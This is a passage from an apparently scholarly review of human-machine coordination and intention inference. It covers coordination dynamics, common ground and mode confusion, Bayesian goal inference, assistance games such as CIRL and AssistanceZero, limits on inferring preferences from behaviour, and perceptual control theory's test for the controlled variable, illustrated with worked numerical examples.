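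People could also tell from the hand's movement alone whether it was cooperating or competing, and were right 80.3 per cent of the time. Those who coordinated more steadily judged more accurately, but a correlation among 20 people doesn't show whether the coordination helped the judgement or the reverse. When people were trying to stay in phase, they gave the harshest ratings to a hand that had first helped and then hindered them.

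### What holding on does to a movement

Unlike the virtual hand, whose preference was built into its equations, the participants had an intention. Dechaux and colleagues studied what an intention adds, using one person's two hands instead of a person and a machine. Ten people moved both index fingers in time with a metronome that sped up from one to three beats per second. In some trials they were told to let the pattern change if it began to, and in others to maintain it. The researchers analysed data from eight of the ten.

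Three of the eight never slipped out of anti-phase. The other five slipped when letting go, at speeds between 1.5 and 2.25 beats per second. When holding on, three of those five kept anti-phase to the end and the other two slipped later. But holding on made the fingers waver much more around the pattern at high speeds.

The model represents the intention with one more term, whose strength is c:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ − c sin(φ − φ₀)

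Here φ₀ is the pattern the person means to keep. For someone holding on to anti-phase, departures from it shrink at a rate of 4b − a + c. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the rate without an intention is −0.2, so departures grow and the pattern breaks down. An intention of strength c = 0.5 raises the rate to 0.3, and the pattern survives. In phase is still more stable, with a rate of 1.3, so the intention changes the existing dynamics without replacing them.

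Dechaux and colleagues used a single measure of steadiness that compared the pull back to the pattern with the random noise. It averaged 1.77 just before people slipped in the let-go trials, and 1.20 when they were holding on beyond that speed, although a stronger pull should have made the fingers steadier. The pattern survived in conditions where it should already have collapsed. Within the model, this is only possible if the intention strengthens the pull and the noise also increases.

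The comparison depends on the five people who slipped. Practice or tiredness may also have contributed to the result, because everyone did the let-go trials first. This order was chosen because people in early tests who had practised holding on could not let go afterwards. If the result is right, shaky movement does not always mean a weak intention, so a driver who wavers while pulling against a steering assistant may be quite determined.

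### Building and losing common ground

Moving a finger in time requires agreement about one number. In most work, the parties also have to keep their understanding of the situation in step, and they can overcorrect there too. *Progress Appraisal as a Challenging Element of Coordination* (Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2008) describes an imaginary traveller, Joe, who has agreed to meet a colleague at an airport's car rental desk. The company turns out to have four desks there, and Joe's phone has no signal. If he guessed where his colleague was and walked there while she did the same, they would swap places, like the driver and assistant at k = 1. Joe asks the clerk to ring the other desks, and then only one of the pair needs to move.

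Common ground, or what each party can count on the other to know, makes such calls unnecessary most of the time. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* traces it to three sources. The parties bring some of it with them, as training, conventions and knowledge of each other's habits. They add to it through what happens while they work together, and they gather more from the present state of the work, as chess players do from the pieces on the board. When relay runners share enough common ground, one only has to shout "stick" and the next reaches back for the baton.

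Shared understanding also weakens as the work goes on. The parties receive different data, become busy with different things, or join late and miss earlier decisions. None of this does much harm if they notice. The worst losses stay hidden because one party wrongly believes the other knows something, and the other doesn't realise they should know it, so they don't ask. The first party then takes the lack of a question as confirmation.

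On a flight from Dallas to Miami, the airline's dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms ahead and arranged a new route with the captain and the air traffic controllers. He then turned to the 30 or so other aircraft he was handling. A later control centre, which did not have the full weather picture, put the aircraft back on its original route. The captain accepted this because he assumed the controllers knew about the storms. The dispatcher, the only person who could have explained the change, did not know anyone had reversed it. The aircraft circled south of the storms until it ran low on fuel, and then the crew flew through them.

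The psychologist Herbert Clark's ladder of joint action helps to locate such failures. A message succeeds when the other party attends to it, perceives what is in it, understands it and acts on it. Success at one step is evidence of success at the earlier steps, but not at the later ones. Someone who acts sensibly on a message, for example, has almost certainly read it. The captain had evidence that the controllers were in contact with him, and inferred from this that they understood his situation.

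People repair common ground by reporting what they took a message to mean, updating anyone who was absent, and following up small surprises. But a person who is sure of a wrong reading will report nothing unusual. Explaining the purpose of a request can work better. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* describes a man who asked an assistant to send his "presentation" to a colleague. She sent the slides but not the exercise handouts, which he had also meant. She had no reason to query the word, but she might have sent everything if he had explained that his colleague would be running the same session.

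Machines can take part in building common ground, at least in a simple task. In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2025), people and a computer had to agree on names for ten shapes. The people saw the shapes in grey, with their size and angle, while the computer received only colour and brightness values. Neither had enough information to sort the shapes well alone. They took turns proposing A, B or C as the name for a shape, and their partner accepted or rejected it.

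For one group, the computer weighed each proposal against its own data. It accepted with probability

r = min(1, P(c | s*) / P(c | s))

where c is the category in which the computer has placed the shape, s is its current name for the shape and s* is the name the person proposes. A name that fits the category at least as well as the current one always gets in, and a name that fits half as well gets in half the time. In the other two groups the computer accepted every name or rejected every name.

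After 200 exchanges, Okumura and colleagues compared the names with those that a statistical model would choose if it had both sets of data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the computer's agreement with the model averaged 0.77 when it weighed proposals, 0.72 when it accepted them all and 0.47 when it rejected them all. Rejecting everything was clearly worse, but the difference between weighing proposals and accepting them all was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment, with 69 people, therefore does not show that a machine needs to be selective about which of a partner's proposals it accepts. The people in this experiment were trying to help, and selectivity might matter more with a careless or misleading partner.

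### The signals each party has to send

A machine may have detailed data about its own workings but no measure of what they mean for the job. Feltovich and colleagues discuss the complaint that many machines are "strong, silent systems", which run fully automatically until they fail and then leave everything to the person, who suddenly goes from having too little to do to having too much. To avoid this, the person and the machine both have to send several kinds of signals.

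| What the partner needs to know | Signal from the machine | Signal from the person |
|---|---|---|
| The current goal | Its target, and any change to it | A new goal or a change of priorities |
| How it understood the last message | The instruction as entered, and what follows from it | A reply that shows understanding, not just receipt |
| Whether the work is going well | Progress against expected landmarks, and how near it is to its limits | Difficulty, heavy workload or doubt |
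| Whether it is still taking part | Notice that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant | Notice of taking over or stopping |

Under a rule from the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque, a team member who learns that a shared goal has been achieved, or has become impossible or irrelevant, must tell the others. Because this rule covers any event that ends the work, programmers don't have to write a separate warning for every possible failure.

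If a machine reports only trouble, its partner cannot tell whether silence means that all is well or that the connection has failed. Feltovich and colleagues suggest regular automatic checks that each machine must answer, and an agreed safe behaviour for when a machine loses contact. If no answer arrives, the partner at least knows that something is wrong.

Mode confusion happens when signals about a machine's state are missing or unclear. The person acts, or fails to act, on a wrong belief about which mode the machine is in or what that mode will make it do. The crew at Nagoya at least knew which mode was on, but in other cases nothing prompts the person to wonder whether they have the mode right.

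*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* describes Sarter and Woods's study of one such case, with 18 experienced pilots in a simulator. The pilots programmed the flight computer to approach a runway, with altitude limits at several points. Air traffic control then moved them to the parallel runway. The limits still applied, and a human colleague would have kept to them. But when a pilot entered the new runway into the computer, the software deleted the limits. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the displays.

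Four of the 18 pilots never noticed or never understood what had happened. Another 12 realised too late to avoid breaking a limit, and only two caught the problem in time. Like the captain on the way to Miami, the pilots had false confirmation. They believed the computer still held the limits, and nothing on the displays prompted them to enter the limits again. The study dates from 2000, but the same thing could happen with any machine that drops old instructions when it receives new ones. For example, a programmer who tells an AI agent to work on a different database needs to know whether it will still follow an earlier instruction not to delete anything.

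### What signals cost

Each added signal takes some attention away from other work, and at a busy moment that can do more harm than the missing information it was meant to supply. Air traffic controllers have contributed to accidents by asking pilots for information during a checklist, after which the pilots left out critical steps. Designers have added sounds that play whenever automation is active, but the people who work with it have usually removed them as a nuisance.

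*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* lists four drawbacks of coordinating. The parties wait for each other, spend effort handing over information, waste work when a change of direction does not reach everyone at once, and have more trouble tracing faults when several parties are involved. These drawbacks are why a 400-metre relay has four runners and not 24, although 24 would be fresher. Small delays also add up. Asking for a receipt for an email takes each person five or ten seconds, and a doctor may have to watch a monitor for 30 seconds to see a reaction that used to be obvious at a glance.

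Putting everything on one shared display does not remove the effort of coordinating. In a military exercise, a brigade commander heard about an important event and saw it appear on the large screen his staff shared. He still radioed one of them to point it out, because he could not tell from the screen whether the man had noticed. The display meant he no longer had to pass on the news himself, but it also removed the reply that would have confirmed the message had been received.

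People who work together disrupt each other less by choosing when to interrupt. At the Johnson Space Center, flight controllers who wanted to speak to a colleague on another team first listened to that team's voice channel, and waited if the colleague was dealing with something more urgent. A study of an emergency call centre found that people there also depended on being able to see what the other person was doing. Whether a message is worth an interruption depends on both the message and the work it would interrupt, so a machine with data only about its own task lacks information it needs to decide.

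Sarter and her colleagues had some success with touch, a less demanding channel. They used it to signal changes in the automation, which left the pilots' eyes and ears free. The pilots stayed aware of the changes at the edge of their attention and looked more closely only when one was unexpected. This approach suits information that needs no reply. A question about what the person intends takes up attention through any channel, which is a good reason for the machine to infer what it can from what the person is already doing.

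## Inferring a goal from what a person does

Machines usually use Bayesian inference to infer a person's goal without asking. The machine starts with a list of candidate goals, a probability for each (the prior), and a model of how a person with each goal would act. When the person acts, the machine raises the probability of the goals that made the action likely and lowers the probability of the rest.

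Many systems use the noisily rational model, in which people pick better actions more often, but not always. For a person with goal g, the probability of an action a is

P(a | g) = exp(β Q(a, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(a′, g))

Here Q(a, g) is the value of the action to someone with that goal, and the sum runs over every action a′ that the person could have taken. The number β represents how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost never make a mistake. The machine then multiplies the prior by this probability:

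P(g | a) ∝ P(a | g) × P(g)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the last step is to rescale the results until they add up to 1.

Suppose a cook is reaching for either a jar or a cup, and a robot arm could help with either. The prior is 50 per cent for each. On each step her hand moves towards one or the other, and a step towards her goal is worth 1 more to her than a step towards the other object. At β = 1, she moves the right way 73 per cent of the time and the wrong way 27 per cent. One step towards the jar is therefore e, or about 2.7, times as likely if she wants the jar as if she wants the cup. Three such steps make the odds e³, or about 20 to 1, in favour of the jar, which is a probability of 95 per cent. At β = 3, a single step gives the same probability.

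A high β lets the arm help sooner, but only if that β matches the cook's behaviour. If her true β is 1 and the software assumes 3, her first step will be in the wrong direction 27 per cent of the time, perhaps because she is reaching round a pan. When that happens, the software will assign a 95 per cent probability to the wrong goal.

### A new goal, and a goal that is not on the list

The odds depend only on how many more steps the cook has taken one way than the other. If she takes three steps towards the jar and then changes her mind, she has to take three towards the cup just to bring the odds back to even, and after ten steps she would need ten.

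A machine can respond sooner to a change of goal if its model allows for one. Suppose the cook has a 10 per cent chance of switching goals before each step. The software then moves a tenth of each goal's probability to the other goal before it counts the new step. The table shows the probability that the cook's goal is the jar, at β = 1.

| Steps so far | Goal assumed fixed | 10% chance of a switch |
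|---|---|---|
| 1 to the jar | 73% | 73% |
| 2 to the jar | 88% | 86% |
| 3 to the jar | 95% | 91% |
| 3 to the jar, then 1 to the cup | 88% | 64% |
| 3 to the jar, then 2 to the cup | 73% | 36% |
| 3 to the jar, then 3 to the cup | 50% | 19% |

If the model allows the cook to switch goals, the cup becomes the more probable goal after two steps towards it, even after ten steps towards the jar. But allowing switches also limits certainty about a cook who never changes her mind. However long she keeps moving towards the jar, the probability that it is her goal stays below 94 per cent.

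Neither version can infer a goal that is missing from the list. Suppose the cook wants a bowl behind the jar. Every step towards the bowl is also a step towards the jar, and after ten of them the fixed-goal version gives the jar a probability of more than 99.99 per cent. The probabilities of the listed goals add up to 1, so further evidence only raises the probability of the wrong one. Adding an entry for "something else" helps when the cook's movements fit none of the listed goals, for example if her hand goes back and forth, but here they fit the jar perfectly until her hand goes past it.

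### When the person takes the machine into account

So far the cook has acted as though the arm were not there. Most early work on inverse reinforcement learning likewise assumed that people act as though the machine were not there. These methods use a person's actions to infer their reward function, the rule that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out two problems with having a robot watch people, infer their reward function and act on it. The first is that the robot might adopt the person's desires as its own, so that after watching someone make coffee it wants coffee itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the person's reward instead. The second is that doing a task efficiently is often a poor way to teach it. Someone who makes coffee as quickly as possible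 never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do when the pot has been on the hotplate too long.

An assistance game starts with a random situation and a random set of numbers, θ, that describe what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, but both the person and the robot know how likely each θ was beforehand. At each step, both see the situation, act and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone programming in either behaviour. In some versions, the robot also has a reason to defer to the person while it is unsure of θ.

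In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, in any mix, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52, so the person likes paperclips slightly more. Somebody working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But if the robot started with no view about θ, it can infer from two paperclips only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate is then 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on their own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Acting as though alone is therefore not the best policy, even when the robot expects the person to act that way.

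The same effect appeared in a simulation of robot navigation. A demonstration that went straight to the best spot taught the robot little beyond that spot's location, while one that visited several good spots gave it a better estimate of the whole map. Designers should therefore expect users to act less efficiently when they are trying to communicate something.

The shared payoff also limits what an assistance game can represent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their robot with an employee, who has their own desires, and say that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the robot's lack of information about what the person wants. That is true of a robot arm that might fetch the wrong thing, but not of a booking assistant whose operator earns a commission. Better information about the customer would not remove the operator's reason to recommend a more expensive flight.

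### Settling the goal in one step

Even when a person and a machine share a payoff, the person may be unable to get the right help. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a small building game. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds one block, then the robot adds another. The person wants either a low shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one on top and one at the side, placed in either order. The pair score 1 point for each correct block and lose 1 for each wrong one.

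Take first an ordinary robot, which assumes that the person acts as though alone. Someone who wants the low shape has to start at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can start in either place, so the robot's model gives each place a probability of one half. A block at the side is then only twice as likely under the low shape as under the tall one. If the prior for the low shape was b, the new probability is

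2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, this comes to one third. The robot therefore still favours the tall shape when the person starts at the side, and completes it by putting its block on top. If the person starts on top, the robot completes the tall shape by putting its block at the side. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants the low shape cannot get it. A higher β does not help, because the side is a good place to start either shape.

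Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this with a robot that models the person as anticipating the ordinary robot. Such a person would rather start on top if they want the tall shape, because that rules out the low shape and makes the right response more likely. With b = 0.2 and a β of 1 for the ordinary robot's choices, starting on top for the tall shape is worth 1.76 points on average, and starting at the side is worth 1.32. For the low shape, starting on top is worth −0.24 and starting at the side 0.68. A person who anticipates the robot and chooses well therefore starts on top for the tall shape and at the side for the low one. The robot that models this person can identify the goal from a single block, whatever its prior.

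This depends on the anticipated robot making occasional mistakes. If it always acted on its best guess, it would complete the tall shape after either start, and someone who wanted that shape would have no reason to prefer one start over the other.

The method finds the best possible joint behaviour in a class that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call action-separable games. In these games, every goal must have its own best signalling actions, which are not the best for any other goal. The pair must also be able to signal and still score as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The office-supplies game is outside this class because signalling sometimes lowers the score slightly.

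Other researchers have objected that robots of this kind are more sensitive to a wrong model of the person. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, however accurate the model is, such a robot responds more to what the person does and so gives the person more control. The block game suggests that both sides are partly right. Suppose 80 per cent of people want the tall shape and none of them thinks about the robot. The ordinary robot always builds the tall shape and is wrong for 20 per cent. The new robot is wrong for 40 per cent, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side. But those people can get the right shape next time by starting on top, whereas the ordinary robot will build the wrong shape for the other 20 per cent whatever they do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method by calculation and not with people, so we don't yet know whether people would learn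 to do this.

### A test with people

Most real tasks have far too many possible goals for calculations like these. Until recently, researchers had mostly studied assistance games with about ten goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a blueprint that only they can see, and an assistant tries to help. The pair gains 1 point for each correct change to a block and loses 1 for each wrong change.

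A standard learning method failed at this task because the assistant's guesses about the house were mostly wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates which type of block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses those estimates to try out sequences of moves before choosing one.

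Sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an experienced human player, and with an assistant trained by imitation, in varying order. They did not know which assistant was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the human's helpfulness at 4.0, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. For a simulated person, AssistanceZero reduced the number from 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house.

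The participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed others like them, because its Bayesian update uses a single correction to revise the probabilities for many blocks.

The comparison with the imitation-trained assistant is less informative than the gap in ratings suggests. That assistant's training included only about nine recorded sessions with a human helper, and more might have improved it. The task also left out many difficulties of real work. The goal never changed, the person could always see it, and the assistant had trained on thousands of similar houses.

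### Behaviour that fits opposite goals

All these methods depend on an assumption about how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a machine cannot infer both the goals and this process from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's skills, mistakes and biases. The machine can observe the behaviour, p(R), but not p or R separately.

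Suppose the cook always reaches for the jar. At least three accounts fit:

- She wants the jar, and her planner picks what she wants most.
- She wants to avoid the jar, and her planner picks what she wants least.
- She wants nothing at all, and her planner sends her hand to the jar regardless.

Armstrong and Mindermann extend these accounts to everything a person does, using three reward functions. The first gives 1 point to whatever the person actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else, the second is its negative, and the third is zero everywhere. All three accounts predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, so no amount of watching can tell them apart.

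The noisily rational formula contains the same ambiguity. The quantity exp(βQ) stays the same if β and Q both change sign, so a person who is good at getting the jar and a person who is equally bad at avoiding it produce the same probabilities. The robot arm infers that the person wants the jar only because its designers assumed β is positive.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Their argument that this does not help goes as follows:

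1. Running any suitable planner on its reward function produces the person's behaviour. So a program that describes the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program that describes the behaviour.
2. Given the behaviour, a few more lines of code are enough to write down any of the three accounts above.
3. Those accounts are therefore close to the shortest possible.
4. Any sensible account can also become its opposite with two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward function.

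This requires a programming language that can express these operations briefly. A designer could invent a language in which the right answer is "0" and every other answer is enormously long, but only by already knowing the right answer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person would be longer than the three strange ones. Their support for this is mostly qualitative. Human biases are full of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree, across and within cultures, about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple method for separating wants from mistakes.

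One objection is that the same argument would count against using simplicity in physics, where it seems to work well. A physicist could also describe the universe by laws that explain everything and starting conditions that explain nothing. Perhaps the shortest description of a person's behaviour is a sensible planner acting on sensible wants. But the strange accounts would be about as short, so simplicity would give no reason to prefer the sensible one. The shortest description might instead be about brain cells and contain no wants at all.

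The two minus signs are harder to answer, because they don't depend on the conjecture. Even a small difference in length could favour the sensible account, but how much would depend on the programming language and not on the cook. If each extra bit of program halves an account's probability, and the minus signs take ten bits, the sensible account is about 1,000 times more probable. But in a language with equally short commands for "choose the most" and "choose the least", the other account might need hardly any extra bits.

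People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how they go wrong, and that machines need some too. Even asking the cook requires assuming that her answer is honest, because a cook who always did what she wanted least would presumably lie about the jar as well.

In practice, ordinary mistakes make it hard to infer a person's goal from what they do. Engineers are unlikely to build a robot arm that assumes a cook is acting against her own goals, but they do have to allow for her errors. Someone who presses the snooze button every morning may value the extra sleep, or may value an early start and be bad at getting up. Observing more mornings won't show which is true, yet a helpful alarm clock would let the person sleep in the first case and get them up in the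 second.

### How much a wrong model matters

Machines need assumptions about people, and some will be wrong, so the size of the resulting errors matters. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

Hong and colleagues' discouraging result concerns the worst case in tasks where actions can vary continuously. For any model and any set of observed actions, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but for whom the machine infers a reward function with a squared error more than half of the largest possible. However, they get this result by inventing a person whose behaviour is peculiar at exactly the actions the machine observed.

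The encouraging result needs behaviour to change smoothly with what the person wants. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more attractive to them. The technical name for the condition is strong log-concavity. When both the person and the model meet it,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

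where c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the limit on the squared error, and lowers the limit on the error itself by about 29 per cent. Hong and colleagues found that even some simple navigation problems break the condition, so it is not safe to take for granted.

They also tested the relationship with data from ten people who played *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The machine had to infer where the pad was from how people flew. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a machine that modelled them as experts could easily misplace the pad. As the researchers changed the model from an expert's flying towards the players' own, the error in the pad's inferred position shrank steadily. But the "true" player in this test was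 a program trained to imitate all ten people together, and it probably flew more regularly than any one of them.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) suggests that the kind of error matters as much as its size. It simulated people with various biases and compared a machine that had a correct model of the bias with one that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than any difference between the biases did. In one case, a short-sighted person headed for a nearby reward because they could not see a better one further off. Under noisy rationality, that choice is likely only if the nearby reward is almost as good. When the machine's model of the bias was correct, irrational behaviour sometimes made the person's wants easier to infer.

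A machine can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys the product in flashy packaging because they could not properly judge the cheaper one. A robot that assumes they compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes they had, and the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of what they really want. Something similar could have happened at Nagoya, where the crew stayed in go-around mode because they did not know how to leave it. A machine that assumed they knew how would have inferred that they wanted to go around.

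In the Minecraft study, Laidlaw and colleagues compared several models of people. They measured each model's error in predicting real players' next actions and how much of a house the model built alone in ten minutes.

| Model of the person | Prediction error | House built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-seeking, with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
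| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The two models that only pursued the reward were much too fast and predicted people poorly. Assistants trained with them did worst when the researchers paired every assistant with every simulated person. Pure imitation predicted single actions best, but its small mistakes apparently built up until it fell well behind real players. AssistanceZero trained with the combined model. Even a good model may become less accurate as people get used to a machine and change what they do.

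### Misreading a person in plain view

People sometimes miss another person's goal even while watching them pursue it. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, asked people to watch a 32-second video of two pens on a whiteboard, linked by a pair of knotted rubber bands. The person on the right moved one pen about, and the viewers had to say what the person on the left had been told to do with the other. The instruction was to keep the knot over a dot in the middle of the board.

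In the first study, none of the roughly 100 visitors to a university open day identified the person's goal. Many thought the person was drawing something, such as "a kangaroo boxing with another kangaroo" or a map of Crete. Others said the person was copying the one on the right, or doing the opposite. In an online study, 26 (13 per cent) of the 203 people who had not seen the demonstration before gave the right answer. Once told the answer, about three quarters of viewers in the first study and 68 per cent in the second found it highly believable.

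Willett and colleagues call this control blindness. The knot was a controlled variable, a quantity that a person keeps at a chosen value by acting against disturbances. The better the person on the left controlled the knot, the less it moved and the less there was to notice. The pen moved a great deal, but the other person's hand determined its path, because whenever that hand pulled one way, the person on the left had to pull equally far the other way.

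This is a problem for the kind of goal inference described above, which treats each movement as a step towards some outcome. A machine that compared the pen's movements with a list of possible drawings would make the same mistake as the viewers, and would become more confident as the drawing grew. A driver in a crosswind likewise turns the wheel a lot to keep the car's position in its lane steady.

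Telling people to look in the right place, at the knot, did not seem to help. In a third study, the researchers told 40 people to watch the knot and 39 to watch the pen. Only five people in the first group and four in the second got the answer. But the people told to watch the knot rated how much they had done so at only 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 10, so the study is little evidence of what closer attention would do.

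All three studies used one video of an unusual task, so they do not show how often people misread each other in everyday life. Some of the wrong answers were also nearly right. Willett and colleagues built a computer model designed only to keep the knot in place, and it reproduced the pen's path almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.98. But a rule of moving opposite to the other hand would produce almost the same path, because keeping the knot still requires that movement. The researchers knew which account was true because they knew the instruction. An observer who doesn't know it would have to interfere with the task so that the two accounts predict different movements, which is the idea behind the test for the controlled variable.

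## Measuring intention by disturbance, bodily signals and questions

Just watching a person can mislead an observer, as it did the viewers of the knotted rubber bands. An observer can get better evidence by interfering with the task, by recording signals from the person's eyes, muscles or brain, or by asking the person questions.

### Disturbing what a person may be controlling

In 1890 the psychologist William James compared Romeo with iron filings. The filings move towards a magnet as directly as Romeo moves towards Juliet, so their paths alone don't show that only Romeo has a purpose. But a card in front of the magnet stops the filings, whereas Romeo finds a way past a wall. Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems* uses this comparison to introduce perceptual control theory, which holds that people act to keep what they perceive close to a value they want. The theory's main method,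 the test for the controlled variable, is a way to detect persistence like Romeo's.

The test that Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, describes studies one individual at a time. With a driver as the example, it goes roughly like this:

1. Guess what the driver is controlling, such as the car's distance from the kerb.
2. Apply a disturbance that would change this distance if nobody were controlling it.
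3. Compare the change with what physics predicts. If the distance changes by the full amount, the guess is wrong, so try another.
4. If it changes much less, check that the driver's actions are the reason. A parked lorry also resists a push.
5. Repeat with other disturbances until none of them has much effect.

Researchers have used the test to study how baseball fielders catch a high ball. One theory was that fielders run so as to cancel any acceleration in the ball's image on the eye. Another was that they run to keep the image moving in a straight line. *The Dancer and the Dance* (Marken, 1997) describes how McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser checked these theories with a video camera on the fielder's shoulder. The image's acceleration varied with the ball's path, so the fielders were not controlling acceleration. But the image moved in a straight line whatever path the ball took, which supported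 the second theory. It was important to measure the image itself because the fielders' movements had looked consistent with the first theory.

### The stability factor

A machine that runs this test needs a number for how strongly the person resisted. In an earlier paper, *"Mind Reading"* (1983), Marken used the stability factor:

stability factor = expected variance / observed variance

Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean, so a quantity that moves about a lot has a large variance. Suppose a person moves a figure on a screen with a joystick while a computer adds a slow random push, so that the figure's position is the sum of the two. If the joystick and the push are unrelated, the expected variance of the position is the sum of their variances.

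Suppose the joystick also moves a second figure, which has a random push of its own.

| | Figure moved on purpose | Other figure |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the disturbance | 100 | 100 |
| Variance of the hand movement | 100 | 100 |
| Expected variance | 200 | 200 |
| Observed variance | 10 | 190 |
| Stability factor | 20 | 1.05 |

The hand has cancelled most of the first disturbance and almost none of the second. When the hand and the disturbance have equal variances, as here, the factor is 1/(1 + r), where r is their correlation. If r were −1, they would always oppose each other exactly. The value of r is −0.95 for the first figure and −0.05 for the second. A factor below 1 means that the hand is, on balance, adding to the disturbance.

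The formula does not include the person's target, so a machine can use it without knowing what the target is. In Marken's *Nature of Control* (2014), an online demonstration, the user can hold a cursor an inch to the right of a mark. The average distance from the mark then suggests poor control, but the stability factor is still high. The demonstration calculates expected variation slightly differently, as the variation the disturbance would have caused if the person had done nothing. In the example above, that would halve both factors, so a cut-off for one version can't be used for the other.

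In Marken's 1983 experiment, a person had to switch between moving a square and moving a diamond on a screen each time a tone sounded. An observer could not tell which one the person was moving, because both moved all the time. The computer calculated the square's stability factor from 240 samples and used a cut-off of 1.2, which an uncontrolled square should exceed only 5 per cent of the time.

At the end of seven successive periods, one person's factor was 1.86, 1.14, 2.01, 0.96, 1.96, 0.73 and 1.62, alternating as it should. The other person's results also alternated, but by smaller margins, and one reading was exactly 1.20. These values are much closer to the cut-off than the 20 in the example. When someone moved the joystick without looking at the screen, one of the seven readings was 1.26, a false alarm. With a 5 per cent error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in seven readings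 is about 30 per cent. The true error rate may be higher, because neighbouring samples of a slow movement are similar, so 240 of them carry less information than 240 independent samples.

### Finding the figure someone is moving on purpose

Marken, in *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, turns the method into a game with three cartoon characters. The player picks one and steers it with the mouse to dodge or eat a stream of doughnuts. The mouse moves all three characters at once, and the program adds a different disturbance to each. It then calculates the correlation between each character's movement and its disturbance. This correlation is low for the character the player is steering, because the player keeps cancelling the disturbance. With the numbers in the table, it would be about 0.16 for the figure moved on purpose and 0.69 for the other. The program picks the character with the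 lowest correlation and turns it into a different character. The player can switch characters at any time, and the program should find the newly chosen one.

An observer can also do the test by hand. In Marken's *Detection of Intention* (2012), three cars seem to follow a red one, but two of them are moving along the same path by coincidence. When the user moves the red car off course, only the car that is following it changes direction. Smooth, slow disturbances work best. On a real road, crosswinds and bumps already provide some disturbances, so a steering assistant that senses them could learn something about the driver's target without pushing the car.

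### Where the test fails

The test takes longer when the person makes corrections less often. A driver corrects a drifting car every few seconds, so a minute of data contains many corrections. Someone who likes to keep at least a quarter of a tank of fuel may refuel only once a week, and by the time a machine has recorded enough refuelling stops, the person may have changed their habits or sold the car.

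Intention is also harder to measure when a player has several goals at once. Suppose a player tries to keep two characters steady and moves the mouse to cancel half of each disturbance. If each disturbance has a variance of 100, the hand's variance is 50 and so is each character's. Both stability factors are then 150/50 = 3, which correctly suggests that the player is controlling both characters. But the correlation between each character and its disturbance is 0.71, the same as for a character the player ignores while perfectly controlling another. A program that picks the lowest correlation would choose between the two characters by chance.

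Some goals are also hard to tell apart. On a road of constant width, a driver who keeps a fixed distance from the kerb also keeps a fixed distance from the centre line. Only a stretch where the road narrows would show which distance matters to the driver.

Sometimes the person has the goal but not the skill. In *Audio Control*, another online demonstration of the test, the user has to hold a tone at a steady pitch. The demonstration describes people who could not do this at all and considered themselves tone-deaf. Going by their stability factors, they would appear not to care about the pitch, however hard they were trying.

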